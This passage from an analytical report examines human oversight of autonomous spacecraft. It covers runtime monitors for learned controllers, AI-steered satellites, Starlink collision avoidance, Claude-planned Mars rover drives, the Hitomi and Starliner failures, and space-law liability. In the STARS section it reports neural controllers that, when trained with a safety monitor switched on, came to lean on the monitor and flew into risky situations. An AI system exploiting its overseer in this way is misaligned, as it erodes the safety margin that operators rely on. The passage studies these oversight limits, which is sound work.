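| Measured distance 10 m too long | 10 m |
| True speed 1.6 m/s, measured as 1.5 | 4.5 m |
| Thrusters 10 per cent weaker than expected | 7.5 m |
| All three | It hits the satellite at about 0.6 m/s |

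The speed error looks the smallest but does the most harm of the three, because stopping distance increases with the square of the speed.

Engineers can add a margin to keep the craft out of the zone despite all three errors. The craft would then have to start braking at a measured distance of 172 metres, about 40 metres earlier. This makes approaches slower, and it works only if the engineers know how large the errors can be. No reasonable margin would have covered DART's error of about 130 metres, which is why its collision avoidance needed a separate sensor.

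### The STARS programme

The most thorough work on run-time assurance for satellites comes from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Its three-year programme, Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS), prepared for missions in which neural networks steer satellites while a person on the loop supervises. The team built learned controllers for docking with and inspecting other satellites, monitors to keep the controllers within limits, and a screen where an operator sets those limits. The mission was hypothetical, and the team ran all its tests on the ground.

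The team wrote limits that required a satellite to avoid collisions, slow down as it approached another satellite, keep its sensors pointed away from the Sun, keep its battery charged, and stay on paths that would avoid a collision even if its thrusters failed. A filter can enforce most of these limits at once.

Fuel was an exception because every correction uses it, so a filter that had to save fuel might be unable to enforce the other limits. Dunlap and colleagues instead had a backup controller take over before the craft exceeded its fuel allowance. The controller steers the craft into an orbit where it can circle the other satellite without thrust. The craft won't collide with that satellite there, but it may break some of the other limits.

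They also simulated five craft inspecting a sixth. In one test, they gave the craft a controller designed to break the limits, and the filter kept them within bounds. They then ran 2,000 simulations of 500 seconds each, from different safe starting points. The craft kept within every limit in all the runs when one central system controlled them, but in only 90.95 per cent of runs when each had its own monitor.

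All the failures involved one rule, which kept a craft from facing the Sun if it turned its sensor towards another craft. Each monitor's calculations relied on its craft being able to use full thrust to obey this rule, but sometimes another limit required thrust in a different direction. The separate monitors had data on where the other craft were but not on what they were about to do. When the researchers removed the rule, the separate monitors also succeeded in every run. A craft may therefore be able to obey each limit on its own but not all of them together, so somebody has to decide beforehand which limit it should break.

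A perfect score in 2,000 runs is good but not conclusive, because a monitor that fails on average once in 1,000 cases would have about a 14 per cent chance of achieving it. The main controllers gave no commands in these runs, so the runs mostly tested how the monitors handled drifting craft. The evidence that the filter can restrain a bad controller comes from a few longer simulations.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* reports another problem that arose when the team trained neural networks with the monitor switched on. When the training score did not penalize the monitor's interventions, the networks came to depend on them and flew into risky situations that the monitor had to correct. Without its monitor, such a network could be more dangerous than one trained without a monitor from the start.

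The combined system did better in laboratory tests, where the team flew small drones that imitated the motion of satellites in orbit. It stayed on task and within its limits despite disturbances. The networks and most versions of the monitor finished each calculation in less than 2 milliseconds on the kind of processors that spacecraft carry, so computing power doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

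On the operator's screen, a person can switch limits on or off, change their values and rank them by priority, and the system adjusts immediately. This lets people on the ground influence what the monitor enforces, as long as they have contact. They can also make mistakes, and if someone types 2 metres instead of 20, the monitor will enforce 2 metres. The team had not yet studied how well operators understood the screen.

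### Learned controllers in orbit

The team at the University of Würzburg trained InnoCube's new steering software, a learned controller, entirely in a simulator and then uploaded it to the satellite. Its first test was on 30 October 2025, during a ground-station pass of about nine minutes. The controller turned the satellite to within one degree of its target direction in 114 seconds and held it there for another 276.

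The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) describes this as the first time an AI had controlled a satellite's orientation in orbit. Other learned controllers had already worked in space. GovCIO Media's *NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space* reports that the US Naval Research Laboratory tested one with free-flying robots inside the International Space Station in May 2025.

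In December, the Würzburg team tested an improved version from stored lists of commands, with nobody supervising. They limited each experiment to 15 minutes for safety and to save power. The controller made seven turns in one experiment and six in another, each in about two minutes or less, and settled within one degree every time. InnoCube's ordinary controller settled within one degree in only three of the seven turns and two of the six. But Djebko and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't fair, because nobody had tuned the ordinary controller for high precision. InnoCube's original mission never needed accuracy better than 17 degrees.

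The learned controller also coped with faults that were missing from its simulator, which is encouraging because no simulator includes everything that can go wrong in orbit. The reaction wheels sometimes took up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on. At low speeds they sometimes didn't respond to commands, and their measured speed could suddenly jump by more than 150 revolutions a minute. These faults delayed some turns but didn't prevent them.

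However, the team measured the satellite's direction with the same gyroscopes that the controller used. If the gyroscopes had drifted, the controller would have pointed the satellite slightly wrong and the data wouldn't have shown the error. The results show that the controller followed its sensors well, and the team didn't claim to have measured the satellite's absolute direction.

The experiments also had safeguards besides the spin monitor. The team capped the reaction wheels at 1,500 revolutions a minute on two axes and 700 on the third, although the wheels could turn more than ten times as fast. Based on the team's figures for the wheels and the satellite, these caps alone would keep a satellite that started at rest to about 12 degrees a second around two axes. Around the third it could still reach about 24, above the monitor's limit of 20, so the monitor was still necessary there. During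 training, the team also penalised the controller for exceeding 10 degrees a second.

The improved controller never did anything that would have triggered the monitor, so these flights didn't show whether the monitor would have stopped a bad controller.

AFRL announced a similar flight on 28 July 2026. It sent a neural network to a small satellite, and within a single orbit and without human intervention, the network turned the satellite towards its objective and avoided hazardous conditions. The satellite also carried "watchdogs", which detect when a network is approaching situations that nobody has verified, and "guardrails", which step in when the satellite approaches a set limit.

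Both safeguards ran only in shadow mode, so they couldn't intervene. The flight is therefore much stronger evidence that a neural network can point a satellite than that a monitor can restrain the network. AFRL's announcement omits the date of the test, the name of the satellite and any measure of accuracy, so the test is hard to compare with Würzburg's results.

Both flights involved only the satellite's orientation. A bad turn can waste power or interrupt contact, but it is much less likely than a bad approach to harm someone else's satellite. According to these accounts, no onboard monitor has yet had to overrule a learned controller in orbit.

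### Rockets that destroy themselves

Rockets have enforced safety limits automatically for years. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground tracked each launch and could send a radio command to destroy the rocket if it strayed towards people. On many rockets, an onboard automated flight safety system now does this job. SpaceX's Falcon 9 first relied on one in February 2017.

Before launch, people load a map of boundaries and a set of rules into the rocket's automated flight termination system. During the flight, the system tracks the rocket with satellite navigation and motion sensors. Its computers, which are separate from those that steer, repeatedly calculate where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. If that point crosses a boundary, the system ends the flight, typically by firing explosive charges that break the rocket apart. If tracking data are lost,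 a timer starts, and the system destroys the rocket if the data don't return before it could have reached a protected area.

As with the braking craft, engineers have to place the boundary far enough out that the system has time to act. If the predicted landing point is moving towards a town at 2 kilometres a second and the system needs 1.5 seconds to act, the boundary must be at least 3 kilometres from the town, plus the distance debris could scatter.

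No person approves the destruction of the rocket, so this practice is hard to reconcile with the view that control always requires a live decision. It fits the view that people exercise control before launch, by choosing every boundary and rule. It is also hard to argue that people on the ground would be safer if the rocket had to wait for an officer to react and for a radio command to get through.

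Deciding whether to destroy a stray rocket is unusually suitable for automation. The dangerous part of the flight lasts minutes, the rocket flies over mapped territory, and the decision is narrow. If nobody is on board, destroying the rocket is nearly always better than letting it reach a town. Satellites have no equally simple response, because blowing one up would scatter debris among the others.

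Even this response can fail. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the rocket lost control and the safety system fired its charges. The rocket then took about 40 seconds to break up. The system had correctly detected the problem and given the right command, but the engineers had misjudged how quickly the charges would destroy such a large rocket. SpaceX improved the system before the next flight.

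### What the proofs cover

Unlike testing, the barrier condition lets an engineer prove that a craft obeying it will stay within its limit from every safe starting state in the model, including states that nobody simulated. The proof holds for any main controller, however badly trained.

The proof doesn't show that the craft will do its job, because a craft that brakes and never moves again also satisfies the keep-out rule. To prove more, the STARS team worked with researchers at Stanford on a neural network for docking in two dimensions. They proved that a craft controlled by the network would eventually dock from anywhere in a set region, and would never do so at a dangerous speed. So far this method works only for networks with few inputs and fairly simple motion.

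Proofs about run-time assurance also assume that the sensors are right and that the model matches the real craft. Hobbs and colleagues warn that if a real system differs significantly from its model, guarantees from the model are invalid. InnoCube's slow reaction wheels show how easily such a difference can arise. If the approaching craft's thrusters took 20 seconds to respond, it would coast another 30 metres before braking and hit the satellite at about 0.45 metres a second. STARS researchers developed a method for building a range of possible errors into the proof, but the proof then covers only errors within that range.

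Some models also include assumptions about other spacecraft. The rule for the STARS craft assumes that when two of them approach each other, both will brake. Two craft closing at 1.5 metres a second, each able to brake at 0.01 metres per second squared, need about 56 metres to stop if both brake. If one of them has failed, the other needs 112.5 metres. A rule for cooperating craft is therefore unsafe near a satellite outside the group, which may not brake.

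Finally, as with the lunar orbiter's battery limit, a proof can't show that engineers chose the right limit. Dunlap and colleagues wanted a craft inspecting a satellite to drift safely past it after losing power. Their monitor can't check an endless future, so it checks only the next 500 seconds, about a twelfth of an orbit. A craft could pass that check and still drift into the satellite in the tenth minute, and they acknowledge that the check doesn't guarantee safety for all time.

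The 20-metre keep-out zone could fail in the same way. If the monitor measures distance from the satellite's centre, and the solar panels extend 25 metres from that point, the craft could hit a panel without entering the zone.

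## Whether supervisors on Earth keep real power over a mission

A supervisor on Earth can have a perfect link to a spacecraft and still have no real power over the mission if she lacks data, training, time or authority. Suppose a satellite's solar panels stick out beyond its keep-out zone. To notice the error, an engineer needs data from the approaching spacecraft and enough training to see what is wrong with them. She then needs a working link to send up a better figure for the zone, time to do so before the next approach, and the authority to change the figure, or at least to halt the approach while she asks.

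### Interviews with five space professionals

Designers decide much of how much power supervisors will have before any supervisor is hired. *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics* (Smith, Mott and Williams, 2024) reports preliminary results from interviews with five people in the space robotics industry, and their *Robot, Take the Joystick* analyses the same interviews more fully. Each interviewee worked for a different company, from start-ups to large firms, and their experience ranged from about 5 to 25 years. Most had trained as engineers and now managed projects or companies. Only one had worked as a spacecraft operator.

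The researchers interviewed each person online in November 2023 for 30 minutes to an hour. They asked how the company decides what a robot may do alone, and how autonomy affects risk and cost. One researcher then read all the transcripts, labelled recurring ideas and grouped them into themes.

The interviewees expected space robots to become more autonomous, and all still wanted people involved, mainly to set objectives and take over after an unforeseen failure. But several trusted the software more than the operators. One didn't want people "grabbing the stick and going haywire and burning all of the propellant". Another described a company that had given people an abort command to increase trust in its system, although using it at the wrong moment could make the situation more dangerous. In a third example, the designers of a crewed mission gave astronauts a task that could have been done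 without them, so that they would feel involved.

The abort command gives people real power that the designers would rather they didn't use. It helps only if the operator can tell a good moment to abort from a bad one, which takes training. The interviewees disagreed about whether autonomy saves money. One said that developing it often means "spending $100 to save a nickel" and called humans the cheapest computers available. Another thought autonomy would pay for itself later, and objected to the cost of training dedicated staff for something that rarely happens. That objection is worrying, since most supervisors are there to handle rare events.

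Smith and colleagues recommend keeping people as supervisors but having software check their decisions, especially when they are stressed or short of time. For example, the software could warn a controller that aborting now would leave the craft drifting towards its target. The advice is sensible, but five interviews can't show how common these opinions are. The study is also much better evidence of managers' opinions of operators than of operators' abilities, and the researchers want future work to include more operators.

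### How Starlink satellites avoid collisions

SpaceX's Starlink internet network has so many satellites that people no longer approve each collision-avoidance manoeuvre. In a report to the Federal Communications Commission dated 1 July 2026, SpaceX (2026) counted 207,152 manoeuvres between 1 December 2025 and 31 May 2026, an average of one every 76 seconds. Its per-satellite averages imply a fleet of a little under 10,000.

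Operators first upload their satellites' predicted paths, with an estimate of the uncertainty, to a website called Space-Track. A US military squadron screens these paths against each other and against radar tracks of debris, and sends a warning when two objects are predicted to pass close together. A Starlink satellite manoeuvres if the probability of a collision is above 3 in 10 million. According to SpaceX, the industry's usual threshold is 1 in 10,000.

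A simplified formula for that probability is

*P* ≈ (*R*² ÷ 2σ²) × e^(−*d*² ÷ 2σ²)

where *d* is the predicted miss distance, σ is the combined uncertainty in the two positions, and *R* is the sum of the two objects' radii. If *R* is 10 metres and σ is 200 metres, a satellite using the industry's threshold moves when the predicted miss is less than about 450 metres. With SpaceX's threshold, it moves at about 820 metres.

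The formula can also lead a supervisor or a satellite to the wrong decision if another operator supplies bad data. Suppose the predicted miss is 600 metres. With an uncertainty of 200 metres, the collision probability is about 1.4 in 100,000, and the Starlink satellite manoeuvres. If the other operator claims an uncertainty of 50 metres, the calculated probability is practically zero, and the satellite does not manoeuvre. SpaceX complains that some operators publish overly optimistic uncertainties and that others publish physically impossible paths or nothing at all. It also uses some criteria based on distance alone, which may catch a few of these cases.

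SpaceX recorded 22 occasions in the six months when a satellite did not reduce the collision risk as intended. It blamed 19 on poor or late predictions of where the other object would be, and three on a temporary failure of Space-Track. Five of the 19 involved newly launched satellites, which the military can take from a day to several weeks to catalogue and screen. A person watching each encounter would have had the same bad data. One failure for about every 9,400 manoeuvres is a good record, although SpaceX is reporting on itself and few other operators publish comparable figures.

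### What people still decide

SpaceX could afford to have people approve every manoeuvre. At ten minutes each, eight people on duty around the clock would be enough. But if each case carried exactly the threshold risk, someone who reviewed 12,000 a year would, on average, see only one in nearly 280 years that would have ended in a collision. Some encounters are much riskier than that, but the reviewer would still press "approve" almost every time, and Article 36 dismissed that sort of control as empty.

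People have far more influence through the threshold.

| Six months ending | Starlink manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The first two totals come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) and the third from *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. The count nearly tripled in the first half of the table, but de Selding notes in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX had also lowered its threshold for manoeuvring. That change may have caused tens of thousands of extra manoeuvres, so the totals are a poor guide to how crowded the orbits have become. In the terms that Wood borrows, SpaceX's staff are still in the policy loop, where they set the threshold, but no longer in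 the firing loop, where each manoeuvre is decided.

They also negotiate with other operators, which they did hundreds of times in the six months. If two satellites both move to avoid a collision, they may move into each other's path, so the operators have to agree on which one moves. When another company's satellite is passing through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX usually agrees to what it calls "time-domain deconfliction". The other company is responsible for moving its satellite until an agreed time before the encounter, and Starlink is responsible after that. Suppose two satellites will pass on Friday and the operators set the changeover at Thursday noon. The other company's controllers can plan a manoeuvre on Wednesday without consulting anyone. If they don't move their satellite, or don't move it far enough, the Starlink satellite still has time to act.

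This arrangement gives the other operator's supervisors a period, with an end they know, in which their decision counts. It depends on both sides publishing accurate paths, but SpaceX says that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither paths nor contact details. In the latest report, five of the ten objects that Starlink satellites dodged most often were Chinese satellites, each of which they dodged more than 1,000 times. When SpaceX can't reach an operator before a risky encounter, it moves its own satellite. Apart from the timed agreements, other operators' satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times.

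### The rover drives that Claude planned

A team can also keep its power by reviewing a machine's plan before the craft carries it out. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove across Mars on routes planned by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover, described the test in *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

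Human drivers normally plan a rover's route by marking waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up new instructions. For this test, Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Engineers then ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending the commands to Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

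JPL's description of the routes as created "without the input of human route planners" is true only of the first draft. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work. JPL's engineers then made minor changes. Where the route ran along a narrow corridor between sand ripples, the drivers divided it more finely than Claude had. They could see the ripples better in pictures from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen.

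This supervision was useful because the reviewers had information that the planner lacked, the skill to interpret it, and the authority to alter the plan. They also had time, because the rover was safely parked. The signal delay of about 20 minutes did not affect the review, which took place entirely on Earth.

A simulation that checks 500,000 variables can show that the commands suit the rover's software and where the rover should end up, but it can't reveal a patch of soft sand that is missing from its map of the ground. The Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. Two successful drives can't show that Claude plans as well as the human drivers do without a published comparison against routes that people planned for the same ground.

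Anthropic reports that the engineers expect to halve their planning time this way, and lists less time spent on training as another benefit. Faster planning would be valuable if the estimate holds up, but less training could undermine the review. Today's reviewers learned to distrust sand ripples by planning drives themselves, while their successors may only have approved Claude's plans. JPL could guard against this by having drivers plan some routes from scratch and comparing the results with Claude's, which would also provide the missing evidence on quality.

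### The loss of Hitomi

The Japanese space agency JAXA launched the X-ray telescope Hitomi on 17 February 2016 and lost it 38 days later. Its supervisors had a working link to the telescope, and the data from three passes showed that something was wrong.

According to JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), early on 26 March, after Hitomi had turned towards a new target, its software wrongly calculated that the satellite was rotating at 21.7 degrees an hour. The reaction wheels tried to stop this nonexistent rotation, which set the satellite turning. Its star tracker, a camera that works out direction from the stars, soon measured its direction correctly. But the software ignored any reading that differed from its own estimate by more than one degree.

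Hitomi had a separate Sun sensor that could have exposed the error. The designers had left it out of the check that triggers safe mode because its narrow field of view might have interrupted observations unnecessarily. They had also discussed an automatic alarm for when the software kept ignoring a star tracker's readings, but decided that ground staff could watch for this instead. JAXA found that nobody had properly explained the necessary procedures to those staff.

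| Japanese time, 26 March | What happened | What people could have known and done |
|---|---|---|
| About 04:10 | The rotation begins, out of contact | Nothing yet |
| 05:49 to 06:02 | First pass; Hitomi has turned about 36° | See the wrong direction, low power and odd temperatures, and start to diagnose them |
| 07:31 to 07:44 | Second pass; about 73° | Send a correction, if they had prepared one since the first pass |
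| 09:52 to 10:04 | Third pass; about 124°, with the wheels near their limit | Send a correction, with minutes to spare |
| 10:06 to 10:10 | Hitomi switches to its thrusters | Nothing, out of contact |
| About 10:37 | Hitomi breaks up | Nothing |

The angles assume a steady rotation, and JAXA estimated the times outside the passes. The team had more than four hours from the start of the first pass, including 38 minutes of contact, but JAXA found that nobody assessed the abnormal direction. The operations team was also smaller by then. It had more than 20 people from JAXA and more than 10 from NEC, the main contractor, during the first critical days, but more than 10 from JAXA and fewer than 10 from NEC afterwards.

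Even an alert controller might have made things worse. The obvious response to a satellite pointing the wrong way is to command safe mode, and Hitomi had two versions. One used the reaction wheels, and JAXA's analysis suggests it would have reset the faulty estimate and saved the satellite if Hitomi had entered it early enough. The other used the thrusters, whose settings were wrong. When the wheels reached their limit, Hitomi switched to the thrusters automatically. They spun it faster until the solar panels and instrument boom broke off.

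The wrong settings had been on board for almost a month. Extending the boom changed how Hitomi's mass was distributed, so the thrusters needed new settings. On 25 February, JAXA and a support company agreed to recalculate them, which wasn't in the operations plan. The company's operator had to copy numbers by hand from one program into another and turn the negative ones positive. The operator had never done this before, had no manual, and left the minus signs in. A colleague was supposed to test the result on a simulator, but the spoken request didn't make clear that the new settings needed checking, and nobody checked them. JAXA had the settings uploaded on 28 February without confirming that the test had taken place.

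People therefore had 27 days to find the mistake and a simulator that could have shown it; JAXA later reproduced the runaway spin in simulation. Saku Tsuneta, who directed the JAXA institute responsible, admitted human errors but said that "a bigger problem lies with our entire system" because it had failed to detect them, International Business Times reports. He was right to look beyond the operator, because an organisation that lets one person change the settings for a satellite's last line of defence without a second person checking has given that person more power than they can safely use.

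### Starliner's wrong clock

The people supervising Boeing's Starliner capsule had trouble with their link to it. On 20 December 2019, Starliner launched without a crew on its first orbital test flight. The capsule was supposed to copy the time from its rocket, but a coding error made it do so before the rocket had set the correct time for launch. NASA explains that after separating from the rocket, the capsule therefore behaved as if it were at a different point in the mission. It missed the engine burn that should have put it into orbit. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) puts that burn at 31 minutes into the flight.

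The controllers tried to take charge, but radio interference made the command link unreliable. They eventually got the capsule into orbit, but too late to dock with the space station. A crew with manual controls might have fired the engines sooner, but they would have needed a display showing that the clock was wrong.

The controllers handled a second fault better. The clock error led NASA and Boeing engineers to suspect other mistakes, and they had enough time to review the software for the rest of the flight. They found a mistake in the sequence for separating the crew capsule from its service module, the section it discards before returning to Earth. They corrected it before Starliner reached that stage, and the separation went well. An onboard monitor could have enforced its limits perfectly without finding this mistake.

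People could have found both errors before launch. GeekWire reports that the investigators identified 49 gaps in Boeing's software testing. They recommended better reviews and more realistic tests that covered the mission from end to end. NASA also found weaknesses in its own oversight, and decided to place staff with Boeing's software team and do more audits. SpaceNews reports that 19 further recommendations on the radio problem, including a filter to block interference, brought the total to 80.

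Engineers who can see a problem still need managers who will act on it. Organisational problems remained after Starliner's software was corrected. The spacecraft's later crewed flight also ran into serious trouble, and NASA reports that investigators blamed leadership mistakes and a breakdown of culture as well as hardware failures and gaps in qualification.

### Updates that change approved behaviour

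The official who approves a launch approves a spacecraft with particular software and settings. Hitomi's operators changed its emergency behaviour eleven days after launch by sending it a table of numbers. They didn't have to change the code, which may be why the update received so little scrutiny. It would be sensible to judge an update by what it can affect. A new value for the thrusters used in safe mode deserves more testing than a thousand new lines of image-compression code.

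Urgent updates are harder. Starliner's team had to correct the separation software during the flight, when waiting for a full set of tests could have meant flying with a known error. A team can prepare by deciding who may approve an emergency change, which tests it can never skip, and how to restore the old version. Operators of large fleets can also update ten satellites and watch them before updating the rest.

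An update can also affect people outside the mission. When SpaceX changes its collision threshold, thousands of its satellites behave differently around other operators' satellites. Those operators then have to work with behaviour they didn't approve and may not have been told about.

### Smaller teams and new owners

Missions that outlast their original plan usually have to justify their budget again, and cutting staff is an obvious way to save money. Keeping one person at a console around the clock takes at least 4.2 full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours and an employee works about 40 of them. A team cut from 30 people to six can still keep someone at the console, but on most nights that person will have nobody nearby who understands the thrusters.

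The size of the ground team is part of a spacecraft's safety design. Hitomi's designers left out an automatic alarm because people on the ground would do its job. If an official approves a craft on that basis and the operator later halves the team, the approval no longer matches the mission. The operator should either restore the staff or add the alarm, and someone with the authority to refuse the change should sign off on it.

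A satellite can lose its whole team of controllers at once when it is sold. Suppose a company buys a ten-year-old communications satellite and receives any licences, the command codes, the manuals and a file of test results. The seller's controllers know that one thruster sticks in the cold, but they never wrote it down because everyone on the team knew. The seller had also agreed by email to move its satellite whenever it passed close to a neighbour's. The buyer does not know about the email, and the neighbour's software is still programmed to rely on the agreement, so each side may wait for the other to move at the next close pass.

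On the view that control requires tracing, the sale may end meaningful control of the satellite if the only person who understood it is no longer involved, even though its software and link are unchanged. The two companies could prevent this by operating the satellite jointly for a few months, with the buyer's controllers running it while the seller's watch. The buyer's team could also be required to handle several simulated faults without help before taking over. A contract that transfers the command codes on the day of payment gives neither company a reason to take these steps.

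### Disposal while commands still work

An operator can guide a satellite out of orbit only while its radio, thrusters and steering work. SpaceX therefore retires satellites before they fail, based on how reliable their parts have proved. In the six months to May 2026, it began bringing down more than 400, including more than 40 on a single day in March. By the time of its report, it had lost contact with only three of them before re-entry. The figure in SatNews' *SpaceX Controlled-Deorbit Report Discloses Decommissioning of 260 Starlink Satellites Over Six Months* (2026) is lower because it is the number that re-entered the atmosphere during that period.

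SpaceX accepts that this policy destroys many satellites that would never have failed. Suppose 1,000 ageing satellites each have a 1 per cent chance of losing control in the coming year. If the operator waits, about ten will become uncontrollable. If it retires them all now, it gives up about 990 that would have lasted the year. The operator pays for retiring them early, while everyone else in orbit bears most of the risk of waiting.

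Mistakes do less harm in low orbits because dead satellites re-enter sooner. SpaceX reported four satellites that had failed before it could dispose of them, three of them in June. One re-entered about three weeks later, and the company expected another, at about 460 kilometres, to come down in roughly ten months. A dead satellite at 1,000 kilometres can stay in orbit for centuries.

Retiring a single science satellite is a harder decision, because it ends the mission. Its scientists will always have a reason to want another year, and the engineers may have no clear sign of trouble to justify refusing. The team could agree before launch on the propellant level and radio condition at which disposal begins. Anyone who wanted to keep operating past those limits would have to argue for an exception and show that someone still on staff had rehearsed the disposal commands.

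## Who answers in law for an autonomous spacecraft

If an operator keeps an ageing satellite flying too long and it hits another one, a state answers first under international law, not the engineers. The basic rules come from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Liability Convention of 1972, neither of which mentions software (United Nations, 2002).

| Rule | Which state answers | What for |
|---|---|---|
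| Outer Space Treaty, Article VI | The "appropriate" state | Authorising and supervising private missions |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article VIII | The state that registered the craft | Jurisdiction and control over the craft |
| Liability Convention, Article II | Any launching state | Damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, with or without fault |
| Liability Convention, Article III | Any launching state | Damage to another state's craft in space, but only if there was fault |

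States don't normally answer for what private companies do, but Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes them responsible for all "national activities" in space, including private ones. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a study of AI in space by a working group of eight, calls this remarkable in international law. The Institute's president writes in the foreword that the study is not a formal position paper.

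A launching state is one that launches a craft, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. A satellite can have several launching states. The status is permanent, so a state stays liable for a satellite even years after one of its companies sold it in orbit. The working group thinks liability should pass to the new operator, who controls the satellite. The states involved could agree to reimburse one another, but under the Convention such agreements between launch participants don't stop a victim from claiming the whole sum from any of them.

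Autonomy makes little difference to liability for damage on the ground. If a fuel tank falls on a house, the victim's state only has to show whose tank it was and what it damaged. For damage in space, the state must also prove fault, so how the craft made its decisions matters.

Under these rules, there is nearly always a state that must answer for the spacecraft, but the tracing condition requires more. A state could pay full compensation for a collision caused by software that nobody understood.

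### Supervision with and without a command link

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private missions, but the treaty doesn't define supervision. It could mean that someone answerable to the state must be able to command the craft, or only that the state licenses the operator, collects regular reports and punishes breaches.

The wording gives the stricter reading some support. States must keep supervising private missions after authorising them, so their duties don't end at launch. They are also responsible for "assuring" that these missions comply with the treaty, which is hard to do if nobody can change what a spacecraft does. Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" for each other's interests, and allows a state that fears harmful interference to request consultations. Those consultations would achieve little if the other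 side could no longer command its spacecraft.

But Article VI applies to "the activities of non-governmental entities", so the state's duty is to supervise the company. A banking regulator supervises banks without being able to move their money. Similarly, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can't steer Starlink satellites, but it can use SpaceX's six-monthly reports on their manoeuvres to learn about failures and reconsider the licence conditions.

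Article VIII also supports the looser reading. The state of registry keeps "jurisdiction and control" over a craft in space, even one whose radio failed years ago, so "control" there must mean legal authority. And if supervision required a working link, a state would be in breach whenever the receiver on one of its private satellites failed.

Defenders of the stricter reading can answer that a state that approves a satellite with a good receiver has done what it could, even if the receiver later fails, whereas approving one without a receiver is a choice to give up a means of supervision in advance. They can also exclude passive objects such as NASA's LAGEOS, a metal ball covered in reflectors that has orbited since 1976. It has no receiver, but it makes no decisions and its path is predictable.

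The looser reading fits the text better, since Article VI does not mention commands. Still, a state that collects reports is hardly supervising if no report could lead it to change anything. A sensible test would be what the state could still do after receiving a report of a problem. It ought to be able to do more when the craft has more autonomy.

### A craft with no command receiver

Suppose a company wants to fly a probe that, like AstroForge's Autonomy-1, sends data home but takes no commands, and it builds the probe without a receiver. On the stricter reading, the state must refuse a licence or insist on a receiver that the company promises to use only in an emergency. On the looser reading, the state may approve the probe but must do nearly all of its work beforehand. It could have experts examine the software and require the probe to stay away from other craft, send telemetry daily,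 and carry a timer that disables the thrusters after a set date.

On day 40, telemetry shows the probe drifting towards another country's lunar orbiter. The state can order the company to change the probe's course, but the company has no way to do it. The state can still warn the orbiter's operators and send them the probe's predicted path. This supervision is useful if the orbiter can move, but if it has run out of propellant, its operators can't use the warning to avoid a collision. The looser reading of supervision is therefore hard to defend in a crowded orbit.

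The interpretation of "supervision" could also affect who pays for damage. A launching state can reduce its absolute liability for damage on Earth if the victim's side was grossly negligent. It loses that defence if the damage resulted from its own activities and those activities broke international law, including the Outer Space Treaty. If supervision requires a command link, a state that licenses a probe without one may lose the defence before launch.

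Radio law may settle part of the question sooner. Under Article 22 of the International Telecommunication Union's Radio Regulations, space stations must carry devices that can stop their transmissions immediately by telecommand whenever the regulations require it. A probe that transmits but cannot receive would seem to break this rule, however good its navigation software is. But a receiver that could only switch off the transmitter would presumably satisfy the rule without giving anyone control over the flight.

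### Which state supervises the software

The treaty doesn't define the "appropriate" state either. According to the International Institute of Space Law's working group, most scholars think the term includes at least the state with jurisdiction over the craft. The group gives the hypothetical example of a communications satellite whose operator is in State A. A company in State B wrote and maintains the AI, the cloud server is in State C, and the data centre is in State D.

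The group could not agree on who should supervise this satellite. One member argued that State B, the developer's state, could be responsible because probably only it can supervise maintenance and updates. Others held that the state that deploys and operates the satellite is responsible. The study leaves the question open.

The majority's answer is more practical because State A can make its operator test every update before installing it, and can refuse permission to use software whose developer won't share test results. State B might not know that the software is flying. But the minority's concern about expertise is valid, because State A could approve an update that no one in the country is able to judge. The two states could agree to share the work, with State B inspecting the developer and State A remaining responsible for the satellite.

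### A satellite steers into another

A company in State A operates a satellite that photographs Earth. A developer in State B supplied the learned controller that steers the satellite away from collisions, and the satellite was launched from a site in State C. The controller detects debris on a close path and raises the satellite's orbit. The new orbit crosses that of a weather satellite belonging to State D, and the two collide about 50 minutes later. The company's staff are out of contact with their satellite throughout.

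State D would bring its claim against a launching state. State C is a launching state because the launch took place on its territory. State A probably is too, although scholars disagree about whether a state "procures" a launch when one of its companies buys it. In principle, states that launch a craft jointly are each liable for the full compensation. State C would argue that it only hosted the launch and isn't responsible for anyone who was at fault.

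State B is probably not a launching state, although the decision came from software written there. The International Institute of Space Law's working group found that, during the drafting of the Convention, the United States proposed defining launching states to include any state that "actively and substantially participates" in a launch. Japan's delegation took this to exclude a state that merely built the craft or gave technical help in building it. That was one delegation's opinion and isn't in the final text, but it suggests that supplying software would not make a state a launching state.

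The Convention covers death, injury, and lost or damaged property, so State D can claim for its satellite. It is less clear whether State D can also claim for a year of worse weather forecasts. It would cite Article XII, under which compensation should restore the victim to the position it would have been in without the damage.

If a fragment from the collision falls on a house in a third country, Article IV makes the launching states of both satellites absolutely liable to that country. State D would therefore owe compensation too, although its satellite was only following its usual orbit. The two sides would then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody could establish how much each was to blame.

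### Proving fault

The Convention doesn't define fault, and the state making the claim has to prove it. The collision alone doesn't prove fault, because a careful operator can be unlucky or receive bad data. State D would need to know why the controller chose that manoeuvre.

| What the records show | Who looks to be at fault |
|---|---|
| The controller never compared its new path with those of other satellites | The company for using it, and the developer |
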